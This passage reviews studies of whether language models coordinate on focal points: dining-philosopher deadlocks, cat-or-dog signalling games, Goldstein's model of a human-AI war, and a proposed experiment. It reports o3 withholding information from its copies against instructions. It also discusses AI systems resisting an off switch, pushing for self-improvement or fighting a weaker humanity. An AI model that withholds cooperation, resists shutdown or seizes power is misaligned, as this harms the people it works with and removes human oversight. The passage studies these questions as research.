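Choosing differently from the other players matters even more in the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can get a second fork and they are deadlocked. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the puzzle to groups of five copies of the same model. At each step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down any forks it held or wait.

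| | Deadlock when all act at once | Group's meals per step when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

When the philosophers acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although with only 20 or 30 games per model, GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from chance. Copies of a model that reason alike may all reach for the same side at the same moment, which random players rarely do.

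The deadlock rate doesn't fully measure how well a group did. Philosophers played by GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all ate more meals per step than those choosing at random. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, although a philosopher could still put a fork down. Claude's failures when taking turns happened because its philosophers waited so often that they ran out of time, not because they deadlocked.

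Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini, which had done worst. One round of messages before each action hardly changed the deadlock rate (87%), but three rounds eliminated deadlock. So did telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Asking the model to predict its neighbours' actions, and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork, reduced deadlock to 5%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate was 10%, partly because deadlock requires more players to be stuck at once.

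The researchers conclude that the rules around a model, not its capability, determine whether it coordinates. The rules clearly matter, but the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90% under identical rules, so the choice of model seems to matter too. Discussion and the odd-even rule, the two changes that eliminated deadlock at a table of five with the least ambiguity, also remove the need for tacit coordination, because discussion lets the players agree on a plan and the rule gives them one in advance. The study had no human players for comparison.

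### Working with an unfamiliar model

Copies of one model share the same habits, but a model from another company may not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but the players haven't agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5.

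If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, a signal is worth nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention. Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2, playing as Alice, then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. In the remaining games, it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw.

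Models did better in a game of hints, in which one player shows a card to help the other identify a target card. The models matched the scores of people in an earlier experiment and used similar reasoning. Each card has two features that players can reason from, whereas nothing about a light suggests a cat.

Newer models can also cooperate with unfamiliar partners when they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write and test a program that would play a cooperative game. The models were told that the program would have to work with separately developed partners, but they had no access to those partners while writing it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote some stand-in partners to test its program against. In Yokai, a memory game with cards, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9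 points when paired with each other, and those from GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

Chirra and colleagues also paired the programs with bots trained on records of human games of Hanabi, a card game. Programs written by Claude averaged 19.3 points out of 25 with these bots, compared with 23.8 when the bots played each other. The programs had never played with these bots, but the models that wrote them had far more opportunity to plan than a model that has to name a city once. Good results in Hanabi therefore don't imply that the same models would find people's focal points on a word list.

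### Comparing the same models across tasks

Hayler and colleagues come closest to testing whether success at matching predicts success elsewhere, because they gave the same two models one matching game and several other tasks. In the matching game, one player chooses a row of a grid and the other chooses a column, and they score if the row and column cross at a winning cell. Most of the winning cells lie along a diagonal, so the players need a shared idea of which one to aim for.

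In two other tasks, each model played with a copy of itself, and the two players had to take different roles. In one, they had to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than a turn. In the other, they had to swap ends of a tunnel with a stretch that only one can enter at a time, and they lost a point for every turn this took. The researchers also tested a prompt that advises against any convention or division of roles that could just as well be reversed.

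| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast, with advice | GPT-5.2, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, failures | 34% | 22% | 3% | 16% |
| Cat or dog, failures | 53% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Bridge, failures | 14% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Tunnel, average points lost | 5.6 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |

Without the advice, GPT-5.2 did better than Grok at matching and at the game with the cat and dog. The two models were about equal on the bridge, and Grok was faster in the tunnel. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, but here the model that was better at matching was not better at every other task.

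The advice made Grok fail less often in the matching game but more often on the bridge. On the bridge, one player has to go first, and the advice discouraged the players from choosing who, so they more often stood waiting for each other. Their average score still improved because they stopped causing collapses, each of which lost 1,000 points.

Llama 3.3 allows a rougher comparison between studies. The Llama family's answers agreed more than the students' did on the word lists, but in the number game Llama 3.3 did far worse than people whenever it knew the size of the error. Success with people doesn't carry over reliably even between one-shot games. GPT-oss-120B was a good partner for students on the Bargaining Table but matched them no better than chance on the Nottingham word lists.

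On present evidence, one-shot matching is therefore a poor guide to performance on these other tasks, although nobody has measured the relationship across many models. It is even less clear whether a model that shares people's focal points would work well with people on other tasks. The number game, the hint game and Yokai have human scores for comparison, but these researchers did not pair a model with a person in any of them.

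A direct test of whether a model does more than repeat a favourite answer would use the same options twice, rewarding players once for matching and once for choosing differently. If the options are heads and tails, two copies of a model that independently choose heads with probability *p* will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A pair that always matches on heads would have to change its behaviour to win the second version. Calling the players "player 1" and "player 2" would let them do better, since both could expect player 1 to choose heads and player 2 to choose tails.

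## What the results say about far more capable systems

Nobody can yet test whether people would find the same focal points as AI systems far more capable than today's. The answer could matter a great deal if people and such systems came into conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people and AI systems may lack the focal points that help limit wars between people, such as borders, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons.

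### How focal points limit a war

Goldstein starts from a standard model in which two sides compete for a pot of resources. Fighting destroys part of the pot, so some division is always better for both than war, provided they agree on who would probably win and trust each other to keep the deal. Focal points matter most once fighting has begun. Each side then has to choose between holding back and trying to cripple the other completely. Goldstein gives these payoffs:

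| | Other side fights a total war | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight a total war** | 0.1 each | 0.3 for you, 0 for them |
| **You hold back** | 0 for you, 0.3 for them | 0.4 each |

If you expect the other side to hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns you 0.4*p* on average, while total war earns you 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Mutual restraint and mutual total war are both equilibria. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side will choose total war if it doubts that the other will hold back.

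The table lists "holding back" as a single option, but a side could hold back in many ways, such as sparing cities, staying out of a neighbouring country or avoiding certain weapons. Schelling's example was an island, where the water's edge is an obvious place to stop and any line partway across the land would be unstable. A shared focal point helps each side guess which limit the other will keep, and notice when the other has broken it.

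Extending the table slightly shows how much this can matter. Suppose you are certain that the other side will hold back, but you don't know which limit it will keep, and you get nothing if you keep a different one. If you choose the same limit with probability *m*, holding back earns you 0.4*m* on average, while total war earns you 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only if *m* is more than three quarters, so it isn't enough for both sides to be willing to hold back. On the average Nottingham list, two students matched less often than that, and a student and GPT-oss-120B matched even less often. Two students did match often enough on the list of prizes, where they chose the same item 87% of the time. These figures don't predict how often real limits would fail, because armies can watch each other, send messages and adjust.

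Goldstein worries mainly that the two sides would be too different. Schelling thought it mattered whether a side could respond to a broken limit by breaking the same one. Human armies have a reason to spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI system might have no cities or territory, and no civilians, since any copy could join the fighting. Its data centres might be in human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only the human side. There would also be no precedent from an earlier war between people and AI systems.

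The word-list experiments don't test this. Both players have the same options with the same names, which Ballestero and colleagues describe as a standard assumption in research on coordination. Even on the Bargaining Table, where GPT-oss-120B did well with students, both players can win and lose the same kinds of things.

Symmetry may matter less than Goldstein suggests. His payoffs require each side to expect restraint from the other, but the limit can protect different things on each side. One of his remedies, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that might pair each human city with a computing cluster. Another is to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could centre on its borders. Both remedies announce or build a focal point in advance, so the two sides wouldn't have to find one themselves.

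Goldstein also restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, which are strong enough to threaten people but still have something to fear from them. He compares much stronger systems to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. In his table, if the stronger side's payoff from attacking a side that holds back were above 0.4, it would do better to fight no matter what it expected the other side to do, so no focal point could change its choice.

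### Why capable systems might share people's focal points

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have had many chances to learn what people find obvious, and there is good evidence that they have done so for at least one question. When Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models to name any positive number, 5.8% of the answers were 1, but this rose to 78.8% when the models had to match another model. Habit alone can't explain that change. People had made the same switch in the 1994 experiment, where 40% of those trying to match said 1.

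If one of these models were paired with one of the people who tried to match in 1994, both would say 1 about 32% of the time. Two of those people would give the same number only about 21% of the time. On this question, the models would have been better partners for a person than another person would have been, even though the models were trying to match each other.

Anyone can work out that 1 is the smallest positive whole number, but the models' choice of a letter depended more on knowledge. When they had to match, about half their answers were "e", the most common letter in English text, although it was only their fifth most popular choice when they didn't have to. Many people might choose "a" instead.

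A system that doesn't share people's sense of what is obvious could still predict their choices. Huang and colleagues found that recent models were much better at describing how a population would choose than at choosing like that population. If such predictions improve with capability, a future system might know people's focal points very well. It could then match people's choices in a pure coordination game, as long as they keep to their usual answers.

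Accurate prediction by one side isn't enough to avoid total war in Goldstein's game. Suppose an AI system knows exactly which limit people would like to keep, but people think it will probably break that limit, so they choose total war. The system predicts this and also chooses total war, because it then gets 0.1 instead of nothing. Both sides end up with a quarter of what they could have had.

People would therefore also need accurate expectations of the system, which they have not always had. Students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment expected ChatGPT and Claude to choose low numbers, but both chose 50. A very capable system might be able to correct such mistakes by explaining what it will do, provided people believe it.

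### Why they might not

The later training that turns a model into an assistant can change which options it favours, as Ansari found with numbers. If a future system's behaviour depends more on this later training, its early exposure to human text is less of a guarantee that it will choose the same focal points as people.

People and AI systems might also have to divide things that nobody has divided before. Goldstein discusses two such disputes, over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep a switch that turns AI systems off. A compromise that permits a little self-improvement would make the AI side a little stronger in the next round of bargaining. It also isn't clear what an equal split would mean. The sides could share computing power, energy or land equally, or they could give one share to every person and one to every copy of an AI system. These rules would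 have very different results, and past human choices offer little guidance on which would stand out.

Even a division that stands out to everyone may fail if one side is much stronger. In the bargaining model, if war would destroy 20% of the pot and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from fighting, so both prefer an equal split. If the AI side has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 0.64 from fighting and people expect 0.16. Any deal that gives the AI side between 0.64 and 0.84 would then be better for both than war, but the AI side would rather fight than accept half. When war destroys 20% of the pot, a side prefers fighting to an equal split once its chance of winning passes 62.5%.

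The two sides would then need a focal point between 0.64 and 0.84. People aren't good at finding one. In the experiment with four aces, few players who held three demanded three quarters of the money, and many still demanded half. A stronger AI system might settle on a share that matches its chance of winning while people insist on half.

### What has changed between models

If models chose focal points more like people's as they became more capable, newer or larger models should already match people better than older or smaller ones. No study has directly measured whether they do, but several have measured related abilities.

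Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can change their answers to suit the goal. They asked some of the 301 people and some runs of each model to match a partner's answer, and the others to give a different one. People agreed 31% of the time when trying to match and 4% when trying to differ. Copies of the same model agreed 72% and 27% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro (85% and 12%) adapted better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (75% and 42%), while Gemma 3 27B hardly adapted at all (92% and 93%). The stronger Gemini model evidently did more than repeat its most common answer, but these rates only measure agreement between copies of the same model, so they don't show whether its answers moved closer to people's.

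The broadest comparison of model generations is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their scores on coordination games were similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But each score combines six games, only one of which is a focal-point game, and Affonso gives no separate result for it. The others are two stag hunts, which have the same structure as Goldstein's table, two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, and matching pennies, in which one player wins by failing to match.

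That game would be a weak test anyway. The software labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and shuffled their order. If it did this in the focal-point game too, it removed much of what could make an option stand out. Most of the games also lasted ten rounds, so players could coordinate by repeating whatever had worked. The nine strongest models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against simple programs, and no people took part.

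The study includes Schelling's division game, with 100 tokens instead of $100. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 tokens on average, whereas most of Schelling's respondents claimed exactly half. Two players who each claim 41 leave 18 tokens unclaimed. The averages cover repeated play against different opponents, so a single game might look different. Still, a model that treated half as the obvious claim should have averaged closer to 50.

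Cooperation varied far more than coordination. In ten games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso reports that cooperation fell across generations at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose at Google, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change was steady. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Some of these models also differed in size and faced different opponents. The results fit the view that later training can change how a model plays, but they give little basis for predicting in which direction.

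### Capable models that don't help

A system might understand how to coordinate and still not do it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks over 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, and each copy started with a tenth of the total. Copies could ask each other for what they needed, and answering carried no penalty. All the copies were instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

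A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, had almost no correlation with performance across eight models (*r* = 0.16), but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a more capable model can cooperate much less than a weaker one, but it doesn't show that capability makes no difference in general.

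Yadav and colleagues automated part of the job to separate o3's ability from its willingness. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. It reached only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. They conclude that o3 withheld information.

In the ordinary version of the same test, o3-mini sent truthful information in response to about 95% of requests, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Perhaps it couldn't handle so many requests at once, in which case the test measures ability as well as willingness.

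The copies could talk to each other, so this wasn't tacit coordination. But the finding about o3 is relevant to Goldstein's argument, because restraint in his game requires a system to act on what it understands. A system could know which limit people expect it to keep and still break it, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

### Do models expect too much of people?

The optimistic argument depends heavily on how well models predict people. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, tested this with Guess the Number, a game won by whoever guesses closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. They gave five models 16 versions of the game and collected 50 answers per model for each version. Most versions described opponents like the people in earlier experiments.

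The models usually guessed lower than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says this is because models expect too much logic from people, and that they often lose by playing "too smart". But a lower guess isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is always below the average. The table compares the models' average guesses with the number that would have won against the original participants, which is the participants' average multiplied by the fraction. All four versions have 18 players.

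| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
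| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama guessed too low every time, so the university's summary fits it well. The other models erred in both directions. Against first-year economics students, four of the five models guessed slightly too high, so they underestimated how much the students would reason. In 16 of the 20 cases, the model's average guess was closer to the winning number than the people's average.

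The prompt complicates this comparison because it told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this literally should have guessed like one of the students, but a model trying to win should have guessed lower. The experiment therefore mixes imitating the students with predicting their guesses.

Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes. In the second version in the table, the 70-billion-parameter model guessed 34.1 on average, much like the students, while the 405-billion-parameter model guessed 17.7, well below the winning number of 24.5. If this trend continued, far more capable systems would guess even lower and lose to ordinary people.

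But the largest model's guesses also depended more on how its opponents were described. In another version, the prompt said the opponents had scored either high or low on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. The smallest model guessed nearly the same number in both cases (49.5 and 47.4), while the 70-billion-parameter model's guesses differed by about 5 points (30.3 and 35.0) and the largest model's by 22 (9.7 and 32.1). A system that changes its guess this much could match people well if it has an accurate description of them, but badly if it assumes they reason as it does.

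Success at Guess the Number doesn't show that a model can coordinate, because a player wins that game by thinking a little further than the others. In a coordination game, thinking one step further than your partner can lead you to a different choice from theirs. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the researchers plan to study coordination games next.

### How old the evidence is

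By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The seven models in the main analysis by Aharon and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025. Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025. The number-guessing study included GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Affonso's newest models are more recent, but still at least one generation behind the strongest public models.

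Newer tests don't show a clear improvement in more capable models. In the game with the cat, the dog and the light, the safe choice for Alice is to remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues found that the small Qwen3-14B almost always removed it, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, switched on the light whichever animal it saw. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

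These models were playing with other models. No published experiment seems to have compared the focal points people choose with those chosen by the strongest models of December 2026. Such a comparison would narrow the gap in the evidence, but those models may also be much weaker than the systems Goldstein has in mind.

### An experiment with unlike sides

The most informative experiment would pair people with models in a game where the two sides have different things to lose. One side might have homes, farms and hospitals, and the other might have data centres, backup copies and power stations. Both players would see the same six limits on attacks, such as "attack nothing inside a city" or "attack nothing the other side cannot rebuild", and each would privately choose one of them or total war.

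The payoffs could follow Goldstein's table. Players would earn $4 each if they chose the same limit and $1 each if both chose total war. If only one chose total war, that player would earn $3 and the other nothing. If they chose different limits, both would earn nothing.

Some people would play with another person and others with a model, and everyone would know which. The experimenters would assign the sides at random, so people sometimes ran the data centres and models sometimes ran the hospitals. In a control version, both sides would have homes, farms and hospitals. If all pairs matched less often when the sides were different, asymmetry would make matching harder whoever was playing. If only the mixed pairs did worse, the difference between people and models would matter as well.

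Before choosing, players would also say which limit their partner was most likely to pick and how likely the partner was to choose total war. This would distinguish players who lack a focal point, and so name different limits, from players who name the same limit but choose total war because they don't trust each other.

Two recent studies show that parts of this are practical. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of 24 players played 40 rounds, and some conditions mixed people with AI agents. Players were paired at random each round and earned more when their descriptions of an abstract shape were more similar. The people knew only that a partner might be an AI agent. *TUX* (2026) used a matching task with 241 people and a large set of AI agents to measure how closely each player's answers fitted those of a peer with a similar profile. Neither study gave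 the two sides different things to protect.

To learn about far more capable systems, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several generations of models, using new limits each time so that no model could have read the earlier answers. They could also raise one side's reward for attacking a restrained partner from $3 towards $4, to imitate a growing advantage in power. If mixed pairs came to do as well as pairs of people as models improved, even when the two sides differed and the limits were unfamiliar, it would be much more reasonable to extrapolate from today's models. If mixed pairs did as well only when both sides had cities, the models' improved ability to predict people would not have solved the problem that worries Goldstein.
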